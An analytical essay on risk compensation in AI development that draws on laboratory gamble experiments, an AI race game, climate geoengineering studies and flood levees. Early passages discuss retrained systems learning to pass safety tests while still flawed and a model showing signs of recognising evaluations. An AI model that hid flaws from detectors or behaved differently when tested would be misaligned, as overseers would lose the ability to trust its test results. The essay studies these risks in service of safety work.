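If lessons carry over badly, developers are more like drivers who have tried their new brakes only on dry roads and are about to meet ice. Consider a lab that will release a powerful system only if it is at least 80 percent confident in its alignment method. It starts at 50 percent confidence, so it holds back and tests the method. It believes its tests catch 90 percent of fatal flaws, but they catch 10 percent. When the method passes, the lab's confidence rises to 91 percent and it releases the system, although the true chance that the method works is 53 percent.

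Of 100 labs in this position, 50 have a flawed method, and the tests reveal the flaw in only five of those. The other 45 go ahead and cause a catastrophe. Without the tests, all 100 would have held back. If the tests really had revealed 90 percent of fatal flaws, only five labs would have gone ahead with a flawed method.

The tests didn't make the lab's system any safer, so this is risk compensation with no safety gain to offset. The same is true of bankers who lend more after a decade without a crisis.

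Developers can make systems safer by fixing the flaws that tests find, but doing so may also make a pass less informative. *AGI Ruin* warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Suppose 50 of 100 systems are flawed, tests catch 45 of them, and retraining fixes 30 of those while the other 15 only learn to pass. The number of sound systems rises from 50 to 80, but all 100 now pass. A pass therefore means an 80 percent chance of being sound, down from 91 percent before retraining. A lab that still assumes 91 percent will take too much risk, even though its systems are safer than before.

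These questions already matter in practice. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Anthropic also said the model was more capable than any earlier model and was used with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice by taking them on harder climbs.

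This looks like risk compensation, and part of it may be. People could be giving the model more freedom because it behaves better, or only because it is better at the work, in which case they would have given it the same freedom with worse alignment scores. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how much autonomy users give to equally capable models with different safety records.

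The other assessment, of Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures. In the same passage, Anthropic mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", meaning signs that the model can recognise a test. These signs make the good scores weaker evidence about how a more powerful model would behave unwatched, though they don't show that Opus 4.8 behaves worse when nobody is testing it. A company that takes the scores at face value may relax more than it should.

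In the calculation above, only a flawed method can fail a test, so a failure is a reason for caution however small t is. A pass justifies much more risk only if t is large. A developer who doesn't know whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right could therefore slow down after every serious failure and speed up by much less after a success.

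## Laboratory experiments on rare and severe losses

Most people who make decisions about AI have read about a possible catastrophe and have also used AI safely for years. Psychologists have found that people treat a small risk differently depending on whether they learned about it from reading or from experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor can look up the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. The parents make a *decision from description*, using a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A doctor who relied only on the outcomes seen in past patients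 would make a *decision from experience*.

### Reading about a loss and meeting it

Hertwig and colleagues offered gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click for free as often as they liked, and then they chose one button to play once for real money, at two cents a point.

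In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Of the 25 students who read the description, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of the 25 who clicked.

The readers overweighted the 10 percent chance, meaning they chose as if it were more likely than it was, while the clickers underweighted it. The pattern was the same for a rare prize, with 48 percent of the readers and 20 percent of the clickers choosing a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3.

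Many of the students who clicked had rarely or never seen the rare event. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button, and the chance of not seeing a 10 percent event in seven clicks is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. In the problem with the rare loss, 12 students saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

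Those groups are very small, but many researchers have repeated the experiment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and about 7.5 points when both options were gambles. In choices with a certain outcome, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer.

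A company that holds back an AI system while its rivals continue still faces a gamble, even if holding back looks like the certain option. If the laboratory figures apply to AI at all, the smaller one may be the better estimate.

### How much comes from never seeing the event

Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials, usually the rare one.

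Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though. Some researchers made people sample much more, or arranged the draws so that everyone saw the rare event about as often as its probability implied. The gap in these studies still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Subtracting 14.8 from 20 doesn't isolate the effect of small samples, because the studies used different gambles and some of the remedies changed the task in other ways. Wulff and colleagues also examined the choices in which people happened to have seen an accurate sample, and found that the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

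People may also rely too much on the last few outcomes they saw, which are unlikely to include a rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of final choices and the first half only 59 percent. Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people could decide when to stop sampling, so it may come from stopping after a striking result rather than from poor memory.

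Researchers disagree about whether people underweight rare events that they have seen. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting in decisions from experience and 14 that found overweighting. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separately tested four possible causes of this gap: unrepresentative samples, a dislike of unknown probabilities, the way people receive the probabilities, and memory. On their own, only unrepresentative samples produced a statistically significant difference in choices. When Cubitt and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices, people with accurate samples overweighted rare events even when they had learned from experience.

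The dispute matters for keeping AI developers cautious. A credible description of a rare disaster should restore much of people's caution if they neglect the danger mainly because they haven't seen it. It will do less if a long run of good outcomes dulls their response to a danger they know about.

People can also overestimate a danger and take the risk anyway. In an experiment by Barron and Yechiam, people repeatedly chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 15 percent chance of losing 20. They put the chance of the large loss at about 25 percent, which would mean an average loss of 5 points, and still mostly gambled. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same pattern. They traced it to most people's belief that the losses followed a predictable sequence, which led them to gamble whenever they thought no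 loss was due.

A developer could similarly put the overall risk from AI at 20 percent and yet feel sure that the next release is harmless. In the experiment this reasoning was a mistake, because the losses were random. AI releases differ in how dangerous they are, so the developer could be right, but would need evidence about that particular release. A survey of developers' estimates of the overall risk would miss their beliefs about the next release, so it would be a poorer guide than it seems to how much risk they will take.

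### What the gap predicts about AI

People know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which should lead them to give it too much weight, but using AI every day without disaster should lead them to give it too little.

The first prediction is weakly supported, because laboratory descriptions give an exact probability that everyone accepts, while estimates of the risk from AI range from near zero to near certainty. Hertwig and Wulff (2020), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, treat situations with neither experience nor usable probabilities as a separate case that research on the description–experience gap cannot inform. They give the first reports of COVID-19 as an example.

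The overweighting also applies only to small probabilities. Under prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose between gambles with stated odds, they give large probabilities too little weight. The theory would therefore predict too much fear in someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, and too little in someone who thinks it is 60 percent.

Hertwig and Wulff point out that people tend to judge a danger as more likely when a description breaks it down into specific kinds of harm. A warning that mentions engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control may therefore frighten people more than one that mentions only "catastrophic risk", even if both cover the same events.

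The second prediction, that safe experience leads to underweighting, seems stronger. In one of Hertwig and Wulff's examples, a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 children out of 10,000. A doctor would have to give 23,024 doses to have a 99 percent chance of seeing one. Doctors who rely on memory will mostly conclude that the vaccine doesn't cause seizures.

If a catastrophe can happen only once, everyone still making choices is like the 12 students who had seen too few losses. People's safe experience with AI also comes from weaker models, so it may be a poor guide to the next model.

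The experiments gave each person one kind of information, so they can't settle how someone who both works with AI every day and reads about its dangers will behave. The results might suggest that people who work with AI every day will worry less than people who only read about the danger, but some of the people who worry most work at AI companies, where they also read more about the danger than almost anyone.

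### Warnings and safe experience together

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested this combination directly. Its 62 participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $15. Half read a warning about this loss before they started. The rest read it after 50 choices, along with a statement that the danger had been there from the beginning.

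Barron and colleagues excluded the four people who lost the $15 from the analysis. The exclusion, normally a weakness, makes the remaining sample a better comparison for a one-shot catastrophe, because everyone in it had been warned of the loss but had not experienced it.

By the second half of the experiment, both groups had the same warning and 50 rounds of experience. Someone who combined the two correctly would act the same way whichever came first, but people who got the warning late chose the dangerous button 19 percent more often than those who got it early. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but Barron and colleagues ran five experiments and report that the effect held up, even when people faced the consequences only at the end.

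They give two reasons why early warnings work better. People give more weight to a warning that arrives when they first think about a decision. An early warning also makes their first choices more careful, and people tend to stick with what they have been doing.

A hundred presses of the dangerous button would earn about $11.49 on average, compared with $10 from the safe button, so choosing it wasn't necessarily foolish. The experiment shows that safe experience weakened the effect of a warning, but it can't show that people took too much risk.

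Barron and colleagues also describe the case of cisapride, a stomach drug. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration required a prominent warning on the drug's label after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths. Use then fell by 17 percent among new patients but rose by 2 percent among people who had already taken it. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and existing patients may have had good reasons to continue, such as knowing that it helped them. An AI company with several years of uneventful releases is more like the existing patients. Companies would probably do better to set their limits before those uneventful years than to rely on a warning afterwards.

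Hertwig and Wulff conclude in their review that people often rely on experience over a description when the two conflict, and sometimes ignore the description altogether. They cite an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose between described gambles. Most disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback, even though people still had the descriptions.

More information can lead people to take more risks. Technion's *Information as a Sedative* describes a game in which people chose where to live in a region with simulated earthquakes. Some villages were better places to live in normal times but more likely to suffer an earthquake. Each day, some players learned only what had happened to their own home, while others got a report on every home. The more players learned, the more they tended to choose the dangerous villages. According to the University of New South Wales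 (UNSW, 2015), the full reports seemed to reinforce the lesson that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) studies the same problem with repeated summaries of past outcomes. Such summaries are descriptions, but they mostly describe safe experience. A regulator who published a monthly count of serious AI accidents could have the same problem, since a long row of zeros, though accurate, would probably reassure people more than it should.

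A summary could instead describe future risk. A constant 1 percent chance of disaster per release, which sounds small, adds up to a 26 percent chance over 30 releases. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, argue that stating the risk over a longer period could get more people to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance. They leave open whether the effect lasts.

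People do react when a simulated disaster happens. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) combined seven experiments with 841 participants. A single large disaster drove people out of the affected region more strongly than repeated small ones, although the overall risk was the same. A large warning shot might therefore make people more cautious about AI than many minor incidents would, at least for a while. Hertwig and Wulff mention drivers who broke the speed limit much less often for two months after a severe collision, and suggest that this kind of caution fades as safe trips accumulate.

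### An AI race in the laboratory

The people in these experiments had no competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each in the role of a company racing the other for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe move. A Safe move took the company forward one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more right away, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

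The danger was a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer one. Its probability was

maximum risk × share of Unsafe moves

where the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for instance, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

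Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum. They found no difference. The average share of Unsafe moves was 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group. It was 64.0 percent in the 10 percent group, which they added later. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict how they played.

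In a simplified model of the game, playing Unsafe from the start made sense at the 10 and 60 percent levels, but at 90 percent the best approach was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. The players didn't make this change at 90 percent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of risk compensation. Suppose a safety advance lowered the maximum risk from 60 to 10 percent. If players still chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time, a typical winner's risk of a setback would fall from 33.5 to 5.6 percent. At the 10 percent maximum, they actually chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, which gives a risk of 6.4 percent. The extra Unsafe moves offset about 3 percent of the reduction in risk.

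That is much smaller than the offsets in motor racing, but it is only a rough guide, because the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans, for example, made up about two thirds of the 10 percent group and less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. The players were also already taking a lot of risk, so they had little caution to give up.

The players did seem to pay attention to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to play Unsafe more often, though the evidence for this is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that neither pattern establishes cause and effect. In the type of model they had planned in advance, the effect of the opponent's last move narrowly missed statistical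 significance.

If the pattern is real, a company that felt safer and sped up could lead rivals to speed up too, even if they were no more confident than before, much as in the model of two rival states. Most of the extra risk would then come from companies whose answers to a survey of beliefs would not have changed.

The stakes were tiny, with participants getting £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5. The setback was also private, so a reckless company could ruin only itself and a careful one was safe. In a race towards dangerous AI, a careful company can be destroyed by its rival's mistake, which in the economic models removes much of its reason to be careful. A shared catastrophe might therefore produce less restraint than this game did, while much higher stakes might produce more. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

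### When the whole group can lose

In another kind of game, the players face a shared disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to study climate change, and researchers have since adapted it to other topics, including solar geoengineering.

Thirty groups of six students played a game in which each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, the whole group faced a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of that money, depending on the treatment. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

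Each member's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to keep. At a 90 percent risk, paying that share is far better than paying nothing and missing the target, which leaves €4 on average. At 50 percent, both choices leave €20 on average. At 10 percent, a group does better by paying nothing, which leaves each member with €36 on average.

At the highest risk, five of the ten groups reached the target, and the others came close. Only one group reached it at 50 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent.

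The risk in this game resembles the danger that remains if everyone fails to hold back. If a safety advance lowered that danger, groups would have less to fear from missing the target. The table compares the actual results with what would have happened if half of the groups had still reached the target at every risk level.

| Chance of losing everything after missing the target | Groups that reached the target | Overall chance of losing everything | Overall chance if half had still reached it |
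|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 45% | 25% |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 10% | 5% |

If groups had kept meeting the target as often, lowering the danger from 90 to 50 percent would have cut the overall chance of disaster by 20 points. Instead, so many more groups missed the target that the overall chance didn't fall at all, which is a complete offset. Lowering the danger from 90 to 10 percent would have cut the overall chance by 40 points if behavior hadn't changed. The actual cut was 35 points, an offset of about 13 percent.

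Trammell's model with a ceiling has a similar shape. But there were only ten groups at each level, so the exact numbers mean little. If one more group had reached the target at 50 percent, the offset would have been 75 percent. The groups that failed also kept more of their money, so they got something in return for the extra risk.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in 2012 in which groups of ten had to contribute a threshold amount to avoid a catastrophe. When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups contributed so little that catastrophe was virtually certain. Uncertainty about how much people would lose in the catastrophe made much less difference.

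A simplified example shows why it matters whether people know the threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten people €15, and contributing one more unit costs €1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149, whoever contributes the last unit avoids a €15 loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but just 15 cents to the person who pays €1 for it.

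In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Behaviour changed sharply once the range was narrow enough, and groups then often stayed safe.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it, so AI companies and governments face something like the wide-range version. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds could help them hold back together even if it made no system safer. A safety method of unknown strength could raise the threshold but make everyone less sure where it is, which could weaken an agreement that depended on a clear limit.

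### Small losses and final ones

Each of Milinski's groups of six students played only once, so they couldn't use the result to do better next time, but the researchers could run the game again with another group. Researchers can therefore collect statistics in a laboratory about decisions that allow no second attempt. The groups had never seen the loss happen, yet they showed less restraint when the stated risk was lower. People evidently don't need to see outcomes to respond to a change in risk.

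The experiments are much less useful for predicting how strongly people would respond to a real catastrophe, because participants stood to gain or lose only a few euros. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the size of the description–experience gap, which is mildly reassuring. But they compared no payment with small payments, and people might fear losing everything they value in a way that no payment can reproduce.

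The participants also believed the probabilities they read and had little reason to doubt them. An AI company that stands to earn billions from a release has a strong incentive to look for flaws in an unwelcome risk estimate, and it can usually find an expert who will give it a lower one. Companies also decide through boards, safety teams and investors, while nearly all of these experiments tested students or online volunteers who decided alone.

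The race and collective-risk games compared separate groups at different levels of risk, so they can't show how people used to one level of danger behave when it drops. A closer test of risk compensation would let the same groups play for a while without a disaster and then offer them a real but imperfect safety improvement. One failure would end the game for everyone, and the groups would have only test results to judge how well the improvement worked.

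## Surveys and games on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal would imitate a large volcano by spraying sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere. When Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, global temperatures fell by about half a degree Celsius and did not recover until 1819, according to *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024). Nobody has yet tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate.

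Many climate experts worry that people who hear about solar geoengineering will lose interest in cutting emissions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists this among the technology's open questions. Researchers usually call the effect moral hazard, a term from insurance, but it is a form of risk compensation.

Solar geoengineering is closer to the AI case than road safety is. Climate change is global and partly irreversible, because past carbon emissions will keep warming the planet for centuries. Nobody has seen solar geoengineering succeed or fail, so people can react only to what they read or hear about it. A minister who learns that a laboratory has made progress on alignment is in much the same position.

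### What people do after reading about it

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each, to keep or to spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50 kg cut in carbon dioxide. One group had read only about climate change. Another had also read about spraying sulphur and its benefits and risks. A third had read a longer text about climate change, to test whether extra reading made a difference by itself.

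In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on a carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. About half had just read a short explanation of solar geoengineering.

In both experiments, people could easily tell that the subject was climate change. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, hid this from their 2,284 American participants by mixing the climate text with texts on abortion and gene editing. Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to a climate charity and click on a link to a climate petition. The table compares those who read about geoengineering with those who read about ordinary ways of cutting emissions.

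| What people did | Without reading about geoengineering | After reading about it |
|---|---|---|
| Germans: offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.00 (4.22 with the longer climate text) | 4.59 |
| US referendum: would vote for the carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| US donations: gave to the climate charity | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| US donations: clicked on the climate petition | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| US donations: support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.71 |

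None of these differences is statistically significant. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Merk's team did find a significant increase of about 0.8 offsets, and Cherry's team found a significant increase of 3.5 percentage points in support for the tax. But some of the adjustments used answers people gave after the reading, such as whether they felt morally obliged to help with climate change. If the text changed those answers, adjusting for them can bias the result. Merk's team also left out almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they had rushed or had answered "don't know" to an important question.

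*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using only answers given before the reading. The survey measured 2,509 Americans' support for eight climate policies, and a balanced text on geoengineering barely changed it. In the referendum study, the extra support had come from people with egalitarian and communitarian views. Antoan and colleagues found no such increase among liberals and some signs of one among people who weren't very worried about climate change, which makes the earlier pattern look less reliable.

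A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out some compensation. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo estimate that reading about geoengineering raised the share of donors by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from about −2.7 to +3.9. Only about 15 percent of people gave to the climate charity, and the rest had no donation to cut, so a fall of 2.7 points would mean that nearly one donor in five had stopped giving.

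By far the largest study, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group and had about 340,000 observations. It measured how many people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Advertisements that called geoengineering part of a sensible climate policy did about as well as similar ones on clean technology. More extreme messages sometimes made a difference. Among users whom Facebook had linked to geoengineering or to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, 2.8 percent liked the page after an advertisement attacking geoengineering as an oil-company excuse, compared with 0.7 percent after one calling it sensible. Those percentages represent only about 14 people and three people, respectively. Liking a page is also very weak evidence of whether someone will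 cut emissions.

### When the protection is itself alarming

Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that reading about geoengineering could lower Americans' support for cutting emissions when the text was highly optimistic and suggested that little else would be necessary. Antoan and colleagues point out that a more moderate version had no such effect.

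People might make more effort after hearing about a new protection because the proposal alarms them. They may infer that climate change is worse than they thought if serious scientists are considering dimming the sun. They might also find geoengineering itself frightening and cut emissions so that nobody will need to use it.

Merk and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart. After reading about geoengineering, 42 percent of people said they were more alarmed about climate change and only 3 percent said they were less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed bought about as many extra offsets as those who were, so alarm about the climate doesn't explain the increase. They therefore favour the explanation that people fear geoengineering itself. As evidence, they note that people who opposed even laboratory research on it bought more offsets, but so did people who had no objection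 to the research.

Antoan and colleagues asked about these beliefs directly. People who had read about geoengineering were more likely to agree that failing to cut emissions now would mean using unproven and harmful technologies later. They were also less likely to believe that technology could solve global warming without large cuts. Both changes were small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but clearer than anything in the offset experiment. Reading about a safety measure can evidently make a danger seem more serious, even if support for particular policies hardly changes.

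### What people expect others to do

Andrews, Delton and Kline also tested whether policymakers *expect* the public to do less. They adapted Milinski's game about a shared disaster. Four "citizens" had 100 tokens each, with each token worth a cent, and would lose everything unless they contributed 160 tokens between them. A fifth player, the policymaker, had 60 tokens at stake and could use geoengineering free of charge. Geoengineering had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of success, and only the policymaker knew which. It either prevented the disaster completely or failed without doing any harm.

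The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked, and then decided how much to pay. A citizen who paid a fair share of 40 tokens would keep 60 if the others did the same. One who paid nothing and relied on geoengineering would keep 100 if it worked, or 50 on average if the five possible chances of success were equally likely. Paying was the better choice, but a citizen who was optimistic about geoengineering could easily have thought otherwise.

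The citizens paid the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a follow-up experiment, half the citizens didn't know geoengineering's possible chances of success, so they could be as optimistic as they liked. They still paid about 50 tokens, only slightly less than people whose instructions never mentioned geoengineering.

The policymakers seem to have expected something else. Almost all of them, 99 percent, used geoengineering when it had a 90 percent chance of success, but only 39 percent used it when the chance was 10 percent. Suppose a policymaker thinks that citizens left to themselves will prevent the disaster 80 percent of the time, but only 70 percent of the time if they hear that geoengineering is in use. The group's chance of escaping disaster with geoengineering is then

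at 10 percent: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 73%

at 90 percent: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97%

So this policymaker would hold back a weak technology and use a strong one. If citizens don't slacken, using the technology always helps. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), the original paper on the game, concludes that everyone would have been better off if the policymakers had used it. Some policymakers may have thought a 10 percent chance was too small to bother with, so their choices don't prove what they expected citizens to do. But the result suggests that worrying about risk compensation can itself do harm if it leads people to withhold a protection that would have worked.

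Expectations about others can also lead people to make more effort. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play in groups of three for 15 rounds. Each round, a player could spend up to 100 units on cutting emissions. In half the sessions, players could also use geoengineering for free from the sixth round on, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Players wanted different amounts of cooling, and both too much and too little were costly.

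In the first five rounds, players in both kinds of session spent about 48 units on average. After that, the average was 32.6 units in the sessions without geoengineering and 41.0 in those with it. Groups used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. The others may have kept spending on emissions cuts because these could reduce that player's need for geoengineering.

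In a later experiment, reported in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option generally increased spending on emission cuts, as before, but that spending fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. The players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to spend less on emission cuts, while those it could hurt spent more on them to limit its role.

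This makes sense if people work hardest to avoid needing a protection they don't trust. As the protection improves, they have less reason to do so. The surveys couldn't have detected this, because they compared people who had read about geoengineering with people who hadn't, and no participants were told that it had started to work better.

### From the climate to an alignment advance

Nobody has run these experiments with news about AI safety, so any lesson for AI is an inference. People in the field already know that AI companies do alignment research. They would learn from a reported advance that the research works better than they thought, so their situation is closer to the 2026 game than to the surveys. That game suggests that an advance would lead to some relaxation, mostly among companies and investors who gain from faster progress. People who expect to suffer from a failure might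 push for more caution at the same time, so an opinion poll could show little change on average while the companies sped up.

The effect would depend largely on who describes the advance. Most of the experiments used balanced texts that mentioned risks, but a laboratory announcing its own method has an incentive to sound like the optimistic text that reduced support for cutting emissions. Burns (2022) raised a similar doubt about the game, wondering whether policymakers who had decided to use geoengineering would describe it as neutrally as the experimenters did. He thought their descriptions might make compensation worse.

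The extra effort that people make out of fear probably carries over less well to AI, because a better way of training a language model mostly doesn't sound dangerous in itself, as putting sulphur in the sky does. Some safety measures might still frighten people, such as a plan to have one very powerful AI system police all the others. News of an advance could also draw attention to the problem it solves. For example, someone who reads about a new method for catching deceptive models may learn for the first time that models deceive people.

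Ordinary citizens are also poor stand-ins for AI developers. One person's carbon offsets have no noticeable effect on the climate, and a vote in an imaginary referendum has no consequences. A leading company that delays a release may lose a lot of money, but it may also reduce the danger to everyone, including its own staff. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook study with Merk, says public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company could cite geoengineering to argue against a carbon tax even if no voter drove more because of it. An AI company could similarly cite an alignment result when lobbying against limits on its next model.

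Climate change is also gradual, so someone who relied too heavily on geoengineering would have years of temperature records and hotter summers in which to notice the mistake. The participants had not seen how geoengineering turns out, but they had all lived through some climate change and had some idea of the danger. AI developers who overrate an alignment method may have no comparable experience of losing control.

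Of the game's results, the policymakers' reluctance may be the easiest to imagine in AI. A laboratory with a partly reliable safety method might keep it secret because it expects rivals to respond by building more dangerous systems. The economic models of a perceived alignment breakthrough show that this fear could be justified. In the game, though, the citizens kept paying, and the policymakers who held back gave up a free chance of preventing the disaster.

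## Field evidence from floods, spaceflight and nuclear weapons

People in the geoengineering experiments had a few minutes to react to a protection they had only read about. Outside the laboratory, people live with rare dangers for decades, and some see the outcomes far more often than others. A town on a river may see a serious flood once in a generation. NASA flew 24 Space Shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before it lost Challenger in 1986. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so they have none to learn from.

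### The levee effect

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops small and medium floods, so people behind it gradually forget the danger and build more houses there. When a flood does come over the top, it does much more damage as a result. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Researchers usually trace the idea that flood protection can draw people onto floodplains to the American geographer Gilbert White. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people choose to settle where rivers overflow. He noticed that residents demanded protection straight after a flood and lost interest as the years passed. He also thought that federal flood protection drew newcomers to land that might otherwise have stayed almost empty. Once a flood overtops a levee, the people behind it suffer the maximum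 loss, whereas a reservoir or a deeper channel still prevents some of the damage.

White was more cautious about the levee effect than his reputation suggests. He proposed a plausible mechanism, which others had to measure. He wrote that levees "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas", and he had little evidence that reservoirs and channel works encouraged building.

One of White's examples shows that even frequent outcome feedback can mislead. Brady, Texas, had three floods in eight years and kept preparing for the most recent one. After a flood in 1930, the town built a wall to protect its shops, but a slightly larger flood went over it in 1935. The town then added an earth levee three feet higher, and in 1938 a flood with nearly twice the peak flow of the 1930 flood went over that too. Army engineers then calculated that the creek could produce a flood more than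 twice as large again.

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned the levee effect into a mathematical model of an imaginary town. It works like this:

1. The town grows by up to 2 percent a year, and grows faster the closer it is to the river, which brings trade.
2. High water comes at irregular intervals. If it stays below the top of the levee, nothing happens. If it goes over, the town loses a share of its wealth, which is larger when the water is higher and the town is nearer.
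3. A flood makes people aware of the danger. If they raise the levee afterwards they feel safer, so the shock is only half as large.
4. They raise the levee if this costs less than the flood did and they can afford it. Higher levees also push later high water higher, because the river has less room to spread.
5. Awareness halves about every 15 years, and as it fades the town creeps back towards the river.

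If levees are too expensive, the town floods often, and its residents stay wary and live away from the water. If levees are cheap, they prevent most floods, but the few that get through are catastrophic.

A simpler version from 2015, in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, shows how much of this depends on forgetting. People build on the flood plain until its density, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches

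1 ÷ (1 + 5M)

where M is their memory of past floods. With M at 0.2 they fill half the plain, and with no memory they fill all of it. Memory fades by 6 percent a year, so after 90 dry years less than 1 percent of it is left. In the simulation, levees keep the town dry from 1955 to 2045. Then a flood in 2048 overtops them and the town loses about 70 percent. A town without levees on the same river loses between 5 and 25 percent in each flood.

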